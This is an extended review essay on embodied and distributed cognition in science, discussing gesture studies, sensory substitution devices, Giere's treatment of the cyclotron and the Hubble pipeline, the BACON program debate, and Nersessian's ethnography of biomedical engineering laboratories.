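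Hands can represent the thing studied more directly. Becvar, Hollan and Hutchins observed researchers in a laboratory that studied thrombin, an enzyme that makes blood clot. According to DeSutter and Stieff, the researchers used their hands to reason about how thrombin interacts with another protein, thrombomodulin. Becvar and her colleagues infer that such gestures are cognitive artifacts for developing theory. The label partly fits. A hand held in the shape of a molecule stores a representation and can close around something, which a printed diagram cannot do, but the representation is lost when the hand relaxes. The habit varies between fields. Mathematicians filmed at the blackboard point almost constantly but seldom make gestures that depict anything.

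In her full-length ethnography *Modeling Proteins, Making Scientists* (2007), the anthropologist Natasha Myers studied people who build models of proteins, including crystallographers, who work out a protein's structure from the way its crystals scatter X-rays. In one of her interviews, a postdoctoral researcher demonstrated a mechanism by which proteins on neighbouring cells lock together and hold a developing tissue in shape. Modellers animate such mechanisms on screen and with elaborate gestures, and Myers argues that this bodily work is intrinsic to modelling. However, the researcher had already worked out his mechanism by then, so his performance is good evidence of how modellers pass on what they know but weaker evidence of how they discover it.

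Scientists on NASA's Mars Exploration Rover mission had to reason about a body very unlike their own. Vertesi (2012), in *Seeing like a Rover*, drew on more than two years with the team that operated Spirit and Opportunity. She watched its members use images and their own bodies to decide how and where the rovers should move. One of them told her that after a while "you kind of learn to see like a Rover", a remark that Mazzotti quotes in a review of her later book. Nerlich (2012) describes a two-way process in which people came to treat the rovers as human and themselves as a little like machines. Vertesi infers that these bodily practices also help to maintain social order in the team, which could be true even if they never improved anyone's judgement of the terrain.

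### What a comparison group would add

These studies show that scientists move in ways that match what they are thinking about, but they do not compare scientists who gesture with others who work on the same problem without gesturing. The movements might therefore follow from thinking that happens in the brain and contribute nothing to it. According to the review *Toward a more embedded/extended perspective on the cognitive function of gestures*, the idea that gestures reflect internal processes is arguably the least controversial assumption in the field. Researchers disagree about whether gestures do anything more.

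Understanding a subject well may lead people to gesture more, which would make gesturing look useful even if it were not. *Children's Spontaneous Gestures Reflect Verbal Understanding of the Day/Night Cycle* reports a link between children's gestures and what they could say about the cycle, but leaves open whether gesturing deepened their knowledge.

*Support of mathematical thinking through embodied cognition* describes experiments in which Mingyuan Chu and Sotaro Kita gave young adults spatial problems and allowed only some of them to gesture. People who found the problems difficult gestured spontaneously, and gesturing was associated with better performance. They gestured less as they solved more problems, but the benefit lasted into later problems on which nobody was allowed to gesture. The usual explanation is that people had learned to do mentally what they first did with their hands.

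The experiments are fairly good evidence that gesturing can help people think, but weaker evidence that the hands are part of the thinking, since practised people managed without them. A defender of that view can reply that the hands were part of the process while people used them, as Clark and Chalmers say of a memory module plugged in only when needed. The experiments also make the scientists' behaviour more puzzling, because if gestures fade with practice, crystallographers' gestures should have faded over their years of work. Perhaps researchers keep meeting problems hard enough to need the hands, or perhaps they gesture mainly for their colleagues' benefit.

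A direct test would have some crystallographers hold a bar and others keep their hands free while they judged whether protein models were physically possible. If those with free hands did better, that would show that movement helps experts, provided that holding the bar was not distracting. But it would not show that the movement was part of their thinking, for the same reason that taking away the cyclotron physicists' graph paper could not settle whether the paper was part of theirs.

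Brain studies face a similar difficulty. When people read "kick", "pick" or "lick", areas of the brain that control the leg, hand or mouth become active. Critics reply that the activity may spread there from a more abstract store of knowledge and contribute nothing to understanding the words. DeSutter and Stieff accept that nobody has ruled this out, but cite experiments in which magnetic pulses to the brain changed how people performed with such words. They defend the moderate position that thinking draws on bodily simulation, and reject the claim that knowledge consists only of sensation and movement.

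### From vibrations on the skin to objects at a distance

The enactive case rests on different evidence. *Scientific Observation Is Socio-Materially Augmented Perception* (Froese, 2022) relies heavily on sensory substitution devices, which turn information that one sense would normally pick up into signals for another. The neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues built an early one, the Tactile Vision Substitution System. A camera recorded a scene as black and white points, and a grid of vibrators on the user's back switched on and off to match.

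When the camera stood still on a table, users could tell very little apart and felt the vibrations on their skin. When they moved the camera themselves, they became very good at recognizing shapes. After ten to fifteen hours of practice, they perceived objects at a distance in front of them. They could still feel the vibrations, which were sometimes irritating, but clearly distinguished them from the object. Later experiments found that people can come to perceive something "out there" without knowing beforehand how their movements affect the signals.

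Only users who move the camera themselves perceive distant objects. Enactivists explain this by saying that perceiving is something we do, by learning how sensation changes as we move. What Humphreys would call conversion, the device's putting visible things into a form suited to touch, cannot explain the difference, because it is the same whoever moves the camera. This research also includes a comparison that the gesture studies lack. The comparison is imperfect because a moving camera supplies more views of an object than a stationary one, but users still attended to their skin when an experimenter controlled the signals.

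Froese sees the same change in two other places. One is the laboratory that Bruno Latour studied with the sociologist Steve Woolgar. Scientists there might attribute a new result to the equipment, to the people using it, or to a thing in the world. Once they began to accept a statement, it split into the words and an object that the words were about. The scientists then took the object to be the reason they had made the statement, a step Latour and Woolgar call inversion.

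The other is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's account of how an animal perceives its surroundings. A female tick waits on a branch until she smells butyric acid from a mammal's skin, then drops. If she lands on hair, she crawls until she reaches bare skin, and if she finds liquid at about 37 °C beneath it, she drinks. Uexküll held that the acid sets off a sign in the tick's sense organ and that she projects this sign outwards as the smell of an object.

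All three accounts begin with a local effect, on an instrument, a back or a sense organ, and end with an object that seems to exist independently. Froese thinks this happens because practice improves a person's perceptual contact with something in the world. The vibrations are part of that contact, so the user doesn't need to build an inner copy of the object from them. He thinks the rival explanation, that the mind constructs an object internally and then places it in the world, is persuasive only to someone who already assumes that experience depends on the brain or body alone. Scientific observation is therefore perception augmented by society and materials, since an instrument in skilled hands also improves a scientist's contact with an object, with the help of a community that supplies training, concepts and other points of view.

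Users of Bach-y-Rita's device felt the vibrations change with every movement of the camera, whereas the Mars rover team usually sent a batch of commands for a whole Martian day and then waited for the pictures. If objects appear at a distance because sensation follows movement closely, a geologist on the team should not perceive a Martian rock as Bach-y-Rita's users perceived shapes, and seeing like a rover would be closer to informed imagination. Froese says that more direct contact feels more perceptual, but that even heavily mediated contact is never completely cut off from the world. He also cites the philosopher Alva Noë, who suggests that thinking about something remote can be a form of extended perception. But the further perception is extended in this way, the less evidence the experiments with vibrators provide about it.

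### From augmented perception to realism

Froese takes his account to support participatory realism, the view that observers, the world and the interaction between them are all real. Constructivists explain what we experience as reality by what observers do. Froese agrees with them that people always perceive from some perspective and that scientists need equipment and colleagues, but he denies that this leaves the world out of observation. Following Noë, he holds that we perceive an object when our relation to it depends both on what we do and on how the object is. A coffee cup looks different when we walk round it, and also when somebody turns it. If the cup plays a part in our perception of it, and observation is augmented perception, then the things scientists observe play a part in observation too.

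Latour and Woolgar drew the opposite lesson. They wrote that "out-there-ness" is "the consequence of scientific work rather than its cause", though they did not deny that facts exist. They advised against using external reality to explain how facts become established, partly because accepted facts can later collapse. Froese answers that this reasoning resembles an old argument from illusion in the philosophy of perception, and that misperceiving things sometimes does not mean we are never in contact with them. He is right about this, and right that showing how much work goes into a fact does not show that the world contributed nothing.

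He also compares Latour to a user who leaves the camera on the table. Latour came to the laboratory as an outsider and concentrated on its papers, and the scientists told him that his obsession with the papers was blinding him to their meaning. On this comparison, Latour missed the objects because he never learned the skill of observing them. But learning a practice can also lead people to perceive things that do not exist. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new radiation, N-rays. There are no N-rays, but he and other trained, experienced observers, who had instruments and each other's support, reported seeing their effect as a slight brightening of a faint light. When the American physicist Robert Wood secretly removed a prism from the apparatus in the dark, the observers went on reporting the effect as before.

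On an enactivist account, the observers failed Noë's condition for perception because their reports did not depend on how things were with the supposed rays. They could not tell this from their own experience, and only Wood's interference revealed it. Scientists need such tests to find out whether an observation depends on its object, because even skilled observers cannot tell from the feeling of contact.

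Some sensory substitution research raises a similar doubt. In the Tactos system, a person moves a stylus over a tablet to move a cursor across a shape that exists only as points in a computer. Whenever the cursor crosses a black point, a Braille cell stimulates the skin, and the person comes to perceive the shape as a whole. Something independent of the user guides the experience, but the experience alone doesn't reveal what sort of thing it is. Van Fraassen could say the same of a microscope and remain agnostic about the paramecium.

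Froese does offer a more positive argument. Objects always have more to them than we can take in from any one perspective, and he thinks the simplest explanation is that they belong to the world as well as to our experience. But this is an inference to the best explanation, so it will not persuade van Fraassen. Froese also finds reassuring evidence in the limits on what physicists can observe at the scale of particles and of the whole universe, because participatory realism would lead us to expect them. However, he does not derive any particular limit from participatory realism, and physicists who disagree about the nature of reality accept the same limits. His account shows that a realist can accept everything Latour and Woolgar saw in the laboratory, but it gives an agnostic little reason to become a realist.

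### Whether enactivists need the extended mind

Enactivists and defenders of the extended mind both look beyond the brain to explain thinking, but in *4E's Are Too Many*, Scarinzi (2020) argues that enactivists should do without the extended mind. Clark and Chalmers's case for counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind relies on functionalism, the view that a state counts as a belief because of the job it does, whatever it is made of. Enactivists do not divide cognition into jobs that different materials could perform, so they cannot use this argument. Scarinzi also cites Ciano Aydin's objection that a mind must start out inside the head in order to "extend", so the theory keeps the division between inner and outer that enactivists want to overcome. Clark and Chalmers could answer that they begin with the brain only because everyone agrees that thinking happens there.

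Michelle Maiese had already argued that the two views conflict, but for a different reason. Enactivists think an organism actively keeps itself distinct from its surroundings, and she argued that absorbing lifeless tools would blur that distinction. Scarinzi replies that the boundary can move without disappearing. A musician and her saxophone form a new system, the saxophone player, which is still distinct from the room around it.

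In her view, appropriation makes this possible, and it involves two changes. The user's body comes to control the tool as it controls a limb, and the surroundings take on new meaning because of what the tool allows, as a slope does for someone wearing skis. The user also stops noticing the tool, as we stop noticing glasses once we are looking through them. Otto's notebook can meet this condition if he has stopped noticing it and is just finding his way to the museum. If he has to read the page and then think about what it says, the notebook remains something he consults.

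Scientific instruments pass this test only some of the time. A practised microscopist who attends only to the cell has appropriated her microscope. When she suspects that a spot is dust on the lens, she looks at the microscope as an object again, and it stops being part of the system. Scientists have to check their instruments like this regularly to get trustworthy results. Appropriation therefore describes skilled observation well, but it covers little of the checking, which matters just as much in research.

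It is also unclear how much of the extended mind thesis Scarinzi rejects. She says that the mind unfolds through tools and that objects do not extend it. But her saxophone player is a combination of person and tool, much as Otto and his notebook are for Clark and Chalmers. She gives enactivists a reason to reject the functionalist argument, but reaches a rather similar conclusion without it.

Froese and Scarinzi both concentrate on a person using a device, but much research consists of making things happen that would not otherwise occur. This is central to the philosopher Joseph Rouse's *Articulating the World* (2015), which treats science as niche construction, the process by which organisms change their surroundings and so change the conditions under which they and their descendants live, as beavers do by building dams. Experimenters build arrangements in which things behave in unusually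 orderly ways, and in learning to work with these they acquire concepts they could not have used before. On this account, an accelerator belongs to an environment that physicists have made, and need not be part of any physicist's mind or senses. New physicists learn their skills by working in that environment.

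## Large facilities as cognitive systems: Ronald Giere's account

Rouse places the accelerator in an environment that physicists have made. Giere eventually placed the accelerator and the physicists in a single cognitive system. When he observed the Indiana cyclotron in the 1980s, however, he had not yet heard of distributed cognition and, by his own account, did not know what to say about what he saw. He took many photographs of the equipment, sometimes going to great trouble to keep people and other instruments out of the frame.

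In *Explaining Science* (1988), Giere spent three pages on the apparatus and suggested thinking of technology as "embodied knowledge". He meant that physicists build some of what they know into their equipment; the phrase does not refer to the human body. An experimenter who bends a beam with a magnet relies on facts about how magnetic fields act on charged particles. Nobody has to state these facts during the experiment, because the magnet's designers have already allowed for them, although philosophers usually treat them as statements that the experimenter assumes.

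This is a reasonable description of a magnet, but it does not explain how people and equipment together find out anything new. Giere later decided that his way of photographing the instruments had been completely mistaken. He now regarded the whole facility as one large cognitive system made up of many smaller ones. To understand it, he thought, one had to study how people interact with the machines and with each other.

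### The cyclotron and its staff

The cyclotron fired light ions, such as those of hydrogen and helium, at heavy nuclei to investigate the nuclei's structure. Giere thinks "who gathers the data?" is a poor question, because the whole system gathers them. How the system works depends on its organization as well as its parts. The people watching the data come in were most likely faculty members with doctorates who had helped to design the experiment. Those who looked after the detectors might also have doctorates, but were often full-time employees of the laboratory. Technicians, probably without doctorates, kept the accelerator tuned.

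Giere thinks nobody can adequately understand the facility without knowing about these differences in role and status. He does not say exactly what difference they make, but a technician, for example, might be the first to see the beam drift and not know whether it matters to the experiment. The physicist who designed the experiment would know, and would have the authority to stop the run.

One of the smaller systems was the light table in the corner of the control room, where physicists laid a predicted curve over their data. Giere's case for including the sheets of paper in this system draws on his view that scientific theories are families of models. Most models in physics are too complicated for anyone to hold a whole one in mind. Physicists remember a few general principles and pieces of typical models, and work out the details on paper when they need them. So the curve on the light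 table was not a copy of something already complete in a physicist's head, which someone who holds the embedded view can also accept.

Treating the cyclotron as a system designed for a job also gives Giere a way to evaluate it. A low-energy cyclotron reveals little about elementary particles, but it can measure some properties of heavy nuclei very precisely. How well it does so is an empirical question.

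This requires knowing what the task is, which is the subject of Magnus (2007), *Distributed Cognition and the Task of Science*. Magnus counts an activity as distributed cognition if its task would be cognitive were a single mind to carry it out, and the process that actually carries it out extends beyond any one person's body. Whether an activity qualifies can therefore depend on how its task is described. His example is a double-blind drug trial, in which neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug. The trial qualifies if its task is to find out whether the drug works, but not if its task is to keep the patients and doctors from knowing who is getting it, because no single mind could perform that task.

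The cyclotron raises the same problem. Making ions go round is not a cognitive task, and the facility's cognitive tasks vary and change over time. Magnus finds Giere's later example, the Hubble Space Telescope, easier to analyse. Giere takes the telescope's output to be one definite claim, that an image indicates the existence of galaxies 13 billion years ago.

### From distant light to a picture

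Hubble's observation of Abell 1689, a massive galaxy cluster 2.2 billion light-years away, shows how much happens before astronomers can make a claim about the cluster.

1. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) in Baltimore schedules the target. NASA sends the commands from a control centre in Maryland, by way of radio dishes in New Mexico and relay satellites, to the telescope.
2. Light from galaxies far behind the cluster passes through it on the way to Earth. The cluster's gravity bends and magnifies the light, so it arrives brighter but smeared into arcs. SpaceRef's *Natural Zoom Lens Allows Hubble to See Deep into the Cosmos* gives the width of this natural lens as two million light-years.
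3. The telescope's mirrors focus the light, and a filter blocks all but one band of wavelengths. Hubble looked at the cluster for more than 13 hours in total.
4. A detector converts the light into electric charge in a grid of pixels, and electronics convert the charge into numbers.
5. Recorders on board store the numbers. As Frontier Fields' *Hubble Observations* (2014) explains, relay satellites pass them to New Mexico, and landlines carry them to Maryland, for a check that they are complete and accurate, and then to Baltimore. The signal changes carrier several times, but the numbers should not change.
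6. Software removes the camera's own contribution. The steps listed in STScI's *Pipeline Overview* include subtracting the bias, an offset that the electronics add, and the dark current, which is charge that builds up without any light. The software then divides the image by a flat field, which, according to the documentation of acstools, corrects for differences in sensitivity across the detector.
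7. Cosmic rays also leave bright spots, but seldom in the same place in two exposures, so the software can identify and reject them. A program called AstroDrizzle corrects the image's geometric distortion and combines the exposures.
8. Image makers give each filter a colour. In one NASA picture of the cluster, blue stands for blue and green light, green for light at the far red end of the visible range, and red for near-infrared light that the eye hardly detects.
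9. Astronomers interpret the result. NASA's *Gravitational Lens Arcs in Galaxy Cluster Abell 1689* identifies the yellow-white objects as members of the cluster and the blue arcs as distorted images of galaxies billions of light-years farther away. The distortion depends on how the cluster's matter is spread out and on where each galaxy lies behind it, so astronomers need a model of the cluster to work out what the galaxies are really like.

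Summarizing Giere's account in *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, Vaesen remarks that each step slightly modifies the original signal. Several of the later steps serve only to undo the effects of earlier ones. Dividing by the flat field corrects for the detector's uneven sensitivity, and the model of the cluster corrects for distortion by the cluster itself, which acts as a natural gravitational lens. This is a good reason to study the steps together, as Giere recommends, but it does not show that all of them are cognitive.

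### A system with three kinds of parts

Hutchins described the navigation of the *Palau* as one large computation. In *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition* (2003), Giere concludes that the Hubble system is a hybrid of physical, computational and human cultural parts rather than one large computation. The telescope is a dynamic system, one whose state changes over time according to physical laws. The computers that process the data compute in the ordinary sense. The scientists who interpret the images form a human cultural system, which he would study the way some linguists study how people learn a language by using it. He adds that humans are the only agents in the system.

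Giere explains his reasons most clearly in *The Role of Computation in Scientific Cognition*, using the example of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. He holds that computation requires symbols and rules for transforming them. He finds Hutchins's broader use of the word somewhat plausible for a ship, because instruments such as the alidade turn a direction into digits. But a particle collision at CERN involves no symbols, and everything that happens is only a physical process until the equipment turns its final output into digital form.

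He compares this to dropping a ball from a height h. After a time t, its height y is approximately

y = h − ½gt²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. A ball dropped from 20 metres should be at about 15.1 metres after one second. The real ball will be at a slightly different height, because the formula ignores air resistance and the small change in gravity with distance from the Earth's centre. So the ball cannot be using this formula to calculate where it should be. People calculate its approximate height, and the ball just falls.

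Some physicists and computer scientists, including Stephen Wolfram, would say that the ball does compute, because the whole universe does. Giere admits he has no decisive argument against them, but points out that natural philosophers in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, impressed by the elaborate clocks of their day, were just as sure that the universe was a clockwork.

The example of the ball shows that following a physical law is different from calculating with it, but a physical process can still serve the same purpose as a calculation. When the Hubble telescope went into orbit in 1990, its main mirror was slightly the wrong shape, which blurred its pictures. For three years astronomers used software to remove some of the blur. In December 1993 astronauts installed optics that corrected the light before it reached the detectors, which worked much better. Both methods corrected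 the same fault, although only the software computed. Giere's three categories therefore describe how each part of the system works, not which parts do cognitive work.

### What changed in the scientific revolution

Giere thinks people's natural cognitive capacities have changed little since well before the scientific revolution of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, so something else must explain why we now know so much more. Some historians emphasize the revolution's mathematics and thought experiments, and others emphasize its experiments and instruments. Everyone agrees that both mattered, but Giere thinks nobody has explained what they had in common.

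Giere argues that the new mathematics and the new instruments of the Scientific Revolution both created new distributed cognitive systems. Cartesian coordinates and the calculus gave people new kinds of written representation to manipulate. The telescope and the microscope, together with their users, formed new systems for acquiring knowledge of the material world. He writes that "an explosion of new forms of distributed cognitive systems" powered the revolution. He leaves it to historians to explain why these systems came together when they did.

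The claim is hard to test as it stands. Ptolemy used instruments, tables and diagrams in the second century, so distributed cognitive systems were not new. Giere needs to show that the new ones were more powerful, and that they explain the period's discoveries better than changes in patronage or religion would.

The order of events provides one test of Giere's claim. Copernicus published his sun-centred astronomy in 1543, more than sixty years before the telescope. Kepler later worked out that Mars moves in an ellipse, using positions that Tycho Brahe had measured with the naked eye. Giere could answer that Brahe's large sighting instruments and staff of assistants together formed a new kind of system. But if any tool or team that came before a discovery qualifies as a new system, no historical evidence could count against the claim.

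Comparing people who had similar ideas but different tools would be more informative. In the eighteenth century, British mathematicians mostly kept Newton's notation for the calculus, while mathematicians on the Continent used Leibniz's, which makes many problems easier to work through on paper. The Continental mathematicians made faster progress, as Giere's claim would lead us to expect. But they also had well-funded academies in Paris, Berlin and St Petersburg, so historians would have to separate the effect of the notation from that of the academies.

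Jesuit missionaries brought the telescope to China in the 1620s, but nothing like the European transformation followed, which counts against explaining the Scientific Revolution by instruments alone. Giere includes social organization in his cognitive systems, so he could reply that China received only one component. That reply would be convincing only if he had said in advance what kind of organization a telescope needs.

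### The ten-year moratorium

Because Giere counts ranks and lines of communication as parts of a cognitive system, he hoped his approach would also settle a dispute among scholars of science. In the 1986 edition of *Laboratory Life*, Latour and Woolgar called for a ten-year moratorium on cognitive explanations of science. If anything remained to be explained after that, they promised, "we too will turn to the mind!" In *Science as socially distributed cognition*, Brown says that they wanted to make room for a serious sociology of science and assumed a rigid division between cognitive and social factors. Distributed cognition makes this division unnecessary. For example, the rank of the cyclotron's staff is a social fact that is also part of how the facility produces data. Giere therefore concludes that the cognitive and the social overlap.

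Brown illustrates this with a case that Giere discussed with Barton Moffatt. Jacob Berzelius introduced chemical formulas in 1813. In 1834 the chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas used them to represent the reaction of alcohol with chlorine, which he wrote as Ch:

C₈H₈ + H₄O₂ + Ch₄ = C₈H₈O₂ + Ch₄H₄

The first two terms together stand for the alcohol. Each side has twelve hydrogens, and four of those on the right have joined the chlorine. A chemist can work this out on paper by balancing the two sides, without handling any chemicals.

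Giere and Moffatt read Latour as saying that such inscriptions matter because they give authority to the people who control them, which attracts allies and brings more authority. They themselves describe the formulas as tools that turn a hard problem about substances into an easy one about matching symbols. Brown thinks they slightly exaggerate Latour's position, since Latour also wrote that an average mind produces very different results when it works on inscriptions instead of the confusing world. Still, the case shows how two kinds of explanation can apply to the same thing, since solving problems that others can't is one way for a chemist to gain authority.

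Casacuberta and Estany (2021), in *La cognición distribuida en el pensamiento de Ronald Giere*, credit Giere with firmly connecting positions that had seemed irreconcilable. Toon doubts that these connections extend as far as Giere hoped. He focuses much of his argument on Hutchins's computational version of distributed cognition, partly because it is specific enough to assess.

The limit Giere found in Hutchins's study of the ship also applies to laboratories, because describing how a group carries out a computation does not explain the group's choice of representations or their meaning. Cognitive and social theorists of science give competing explanations of both. The sociologist David Bloor holds that "the classification of things reproduces the classification of men". Some cognitive scientists hold that different cultures classify the world in similar ways because of universal features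 of human thinking. We cannot settle this dispute by learning how a laboratory divides up its work.

The same goes for meaning. Bloor belongs to the Strong Programme, an Edinburgh school in the sociology of knowledge whose members argue that meaning is fundamentally social. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists instead explain meaning by non-social factors, such as causal relations between a representation and the thing it represents. They might say that an arc in the Hubble picture represents a distant galaxy because the light came from that galaxy. A Strong Programme member might answer that astronomers first had to agree to count such arcs as images of galaxies. A complete description of the calibration software would not support either side.

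This criticism limits Giere's approach but does not refute it. As Toon says, neither Giere nor Nancy Nersessian, who applies distributed cognition to engineering laboratories, claimed to offer a complete theory of science. Hutchins studied the history of charts to explain why Western navigators use them, and someone who accepts distributed cognition can do the same for scientific classifications.

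### BACON and the sociology of knowledge

Toon also argues that some sociologists would refuse to describe laboratories as computing at all. He draws on a dispute about BACON, a program by Pat Langley, Gary Bradshaw and Herbert Simon that looks for laws in tables of measurements. When one quantity rises as another falls, the program multiplies them. When they rise together, it divides one by the other. It then checks whether the result is constant. For a gas at a fixed temperature, the figures might look like this:

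| Pressure | Volume | Pressure × volume |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 12 | 24 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 |

At higher temperatures the product is larger, so the program divides it by the temperature and gets a constant again. Once it also accounts for the amount of gas, it arrives at the ideal gas law.

In 1989 Peter Slezak argued that such programs refute the Strong Programme, which, as he put it, holds that "social factors are an irreducible component of scientific discovery". He reasoned that BACON has no social interactions, so if it can discover laws, social factors are not essential to discovery. He also inferred that some norms of rationality are independent of any culture.

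Even Paul Thagard, who supported cognitive explanations, objected that the programs were highly simplified and did not fully simulate how people had made the discoveries. But Giere and the sociologist Harry Collins both accepted that a computer that really made discoveries without any social relationships would refute the sociologists. Accepting this makes the sociology of knowledge depend on the shortcomings of a particular program. Sociologists have a better defence, which is that BACON did only the work that remained after people had decided that pressure, volume and temperature were worth measuring, built thermometers and gauges, and supplied the program with usable figures.

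Toon thinks distributed cognition revives Slezak's challenge, because the same computation can run on many different physical systems. If a laboratory is a system that computes, something with no social relationships could in principle perform the same computation. On the *Palau*, for example, sailors called phone talkers hold each message until its recipient is free to hear it. Hutchins describes them as information buffers, and an electronic circuit could do the same job.

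Something like this has happened with Hubble. According to NASA's *HST Mission Operations Fact Sheet* (2018), staff used to contact the telescope, manage its data recorders, load its commands, monitor its condition and report problems to engineers. All of this is now automated. This supports Toon's point about routine operations, but it is weaker evidence about the rest of the work, because people still choose the targets and decide what the arcs mean, the activities sociologists of knowledge care about most.

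A sociologist could also accept that a non-social science is possible and claim only that the science we have is social. Toon suggests that some would be content with this, but others want to defend the stronger claim that science must be social. Thagard has argued that even Helen Longino's view that science is necessarily social is compatible with science done by computers, since a network of computers could reproduce the critical exchanges she thinks objectivity requires.

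Giere avoids the problem differently, by denying that a laboratory as a whole computes. If Hubble is a hybrid, it does not follow that computers could take over everything its staff do. But Toon asks what Giere means by calling the system cognitive. Giere answers that a cognitive system produces cognitive outputs, such as beliefs and knowledge, just as an agricultural system produces agricultural products. Both sides already agree that science produces beliefs, but they disagree about the processes that produce them. Calling those processes cognitive because of their output does not settle the disagreement.

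Giere's sense of "cognitive" is also very broad. He includes whatever influences the specific content of the output, so even galaxies that act as lenses for Hubble, such as those in the cluster Abell 1689, may count as parts of a cognitive system. A sociologist therefore learns little about peer review from being told that it is cognitive in this sense.

### Brown's case for the approach

Brown had argued before Toon that cognition is not the same as computation. In his view, people sometimes compute, but their thinking at its best is also flexible and creative. He uses this to answer Magnus, who doubts that science as a whole has a single task. Brown agrees that it probably doesn't, but points out that a person doesn't either. People's cognitive activities change over time and often have no clear boundaries, yet nobody concludes that people are not cognitive systems.

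To describe such open-ended work, he borrows a distinction between operations, actions and activities from activity theory, an approach that grew out of Soviet psychology. Someone learning to drive has to concentrate on each gear change. For an experienced driver, changing gear is an operation, a routine that serves a conscious action such as driving up a steep hill. Eventually an automatic gearbox can take over the operation. Actions belong to activities, which last longer, have a history and often involve an institution. An activity's aims can change as it goes on, and participants may not know all of them. In Hubble's case, subtracting the dark current is an operation, measuring the arcs in Abell 1689 is an action, and the study of how galaxies form is an activity. Magnus's demand for a definite task makes sense for the measurement but not for the whole study.

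This is a good answer to the complaint that science lacks a single task. But Brown's comparison with people doesn't show that a laboratory is a cognitive system. We are confident that people are cognitive systems because they perceive, remember and reason, and part of the dispute is whether an observatory does any of these things.

Brown also hopes that distributed cognition will let researchers reinterpret many existing social and historical studies in cognitive terms. Vaesen wants evidence that this would explain anything new. He points out that Hutchins and others developed the approach to study practical activities such as navigation, and that nobody has shown it works equally well for producing abstract knowledge. He asks for detailed fieldwork, for example on Hubble, to show that the approach explains more than studying individual scientists does.

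Seifert and Hutchins's research on navigation teams suggests what such fieldwork might look for. Sailors usually work as bearing takers before they become plotters, and this social arrangement helps explain how well the team deals with mistakes. Psychologists and sociologists could both accept that finding without first agreeing on what "cognitive" means. A similar result about the people who run a telescope would support Giere's hopes better than any definition. It might be harder to obtain, because research laboratories keep changing their equipment and procedures, whereas the *Palau*'s stayed much the same while Hutchins watched.

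## Laboratories that build their own models: Nancy Nersessian's account

The laboratories that the philosopher Nancy Nersessian studied changed constantly, and she studied those changes too. She was directing the cognitive science programme at Georgia Tech when a pioneer of tissue engineering asked what her field could contribute to training a new kind of biomedical engineer. She answered that she would first have to find out how his laboratory worked. This led to more than fifteen years of cognitive ethnography in four university laboratories, which Nersessian (2022) describes in *Interdisciplinarity in the Making*.

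Her group collected data between 2000 and 2014 and followed each laboratory for about five years. Altogether, they conducted 253 interviews and spent roughly 1,090 hours watching people work.

| Laboratory | Field | Interviews | Meetings | Hours of observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tissue engineering | 72 | 15 | about 350 |
| D | Neural engineering | 75 | 40 | about 450 |
| G | Systems biology, by computer only | 44 | 7 | about 40 |
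| C | Systems biology, by computer and experiment | 62 | 22, plus 2 with G | about 250 |

Laboratory G's hours are low because its members needed only laptops and often worked at home. Pairs of researchers labelled the interviews passage by passage, and the whole group discussed the labels. The researchers also checked early interpretations with the laboratories' members and hired an outsider to audit the labelling.

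They combined all this with histories of the equipment. Nersessian, Kurz-Milcke and colleagues (2003) explain in *Research Laboratories as Evolving Distributed Cognitive Systems* that they needed both because the people and devices in a laboratory develop together, and newcomers inherit devices that earlier students altered to solve earlier problems.

The group also influenced what it was studying. Its members helped design courses for the students they observed, and one student compared the interviews to "research therapy". Faculty noticed that the students became more reflective about their work. The interviews may therefore have produced some of the articulate talk about models in the transcripts.

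### Three changes to Hutchins's approach

Nersessian uses distributed cognition as a framework for analysis, not as a claim about what exists. She thinks the framework needs three changes to fit science.

Unlike Hutchins's sailors, the members of a research laboratory often start with a vague problem and have to build the equipment they need to work on it. Most of them are graduate students still learning to be scientists. An account of the laboratory as a cognitive system therefore has to explain how both the tools and the people change.

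Nersessian also wants to say more about what goes on in people's heads. One of Hutchins's examples is the speed bug, a marker on an aircraft's airspeed dial that saves pilots from remembering the right speeds for landing. Many writers call this off-loading, because pilots use the dial in place of memory. Nersessian thinks this is the wrong description of a scientist working with a model. She holds that people reason by building mental models, simplified versions of a situation that they can run forward to see what would happen. Working memory limits how detailed these models can be, so it is easier to imagine getting an awkward piece of furniture through a door when standing in front of the door. When a scientist builds a physical model, its behaviour changes her mental model, which leads her to alter the physical one, and the cycle repeats. Nersessian calls this coupling. Enactivists could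 not accept her account as it stands, because half of each coupled pair is an inner model.

Finally, scientists have to justify their results. A biomedical engineer who wants to draw conclusions about arteries from a model has to know which features of an artery the model has and whether the missing ones matter, whereas a pilot can use a speed bug without knowing how it was designed.

### Blood vessels on the bench

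Laboratory A's research grew out of a NASA request for help in finding out how the vibrations of launch and re-entry affected astronauts' hearts and blood vessels. The laboratory's director was then a mechanical engineer working in aeronautics. He came to suspect that even ordinary blood flow affects the endothelial cells, which line the vessels, by rubbing against them. Engineers call this force shear. Biologists, who were concentrating on the chemistry of blood vessels, at first rejected the idea.

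He began with animals, but the effects of shear take about 24 hours to appear, and too much else changes in an animal's body during a day. So he moved the research to a device that the laboratory calls the flow loop. A pump pushes a liquid as viscous as blood through a shallow channel, where it runs over living cells on a glass slide. Researchers then take the cells out and examine their number, shape and alignment. For a wide, shallow channel with steady flow, the shear on the cells is approximately

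τ = 6μQ / (wh²)

where μ is the liquid's viscosity, Q the volume flowing per second, w the channel's width and h its height. Because h is squared, halving the height of the channel makes the shear four times as great.

The flow loop that the ethnographers saw had been redesigned repeatedly. The first version, built in 1981, produced only steady flow. A version from 1989 could also produce pulsing flow, but it stood on an open bench, and contamination ruined more than half the experiments. In 1995 a student rebuilt it to fit inside an incubator.

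The researchers knew they were simplifying. Blood pulses and swirls in much of the body, but they usually kept the flow steady so that they could attribute any change in the cells to a known force. They argued that the flow is nearly steady in some vessels anyway, and that they could add pulses later if they turned out to matter. Using only endothelial cells on the slide was a more serious simplification, because in a real vessel these cells exchange signals with adjacent smooth muscle cells. When tissue engineering made it possible, the laboratory began to grow tubes of living tissue that could contain both kinds of cell. It called them constructs, and hoped that surgeons might one day implant something similar.

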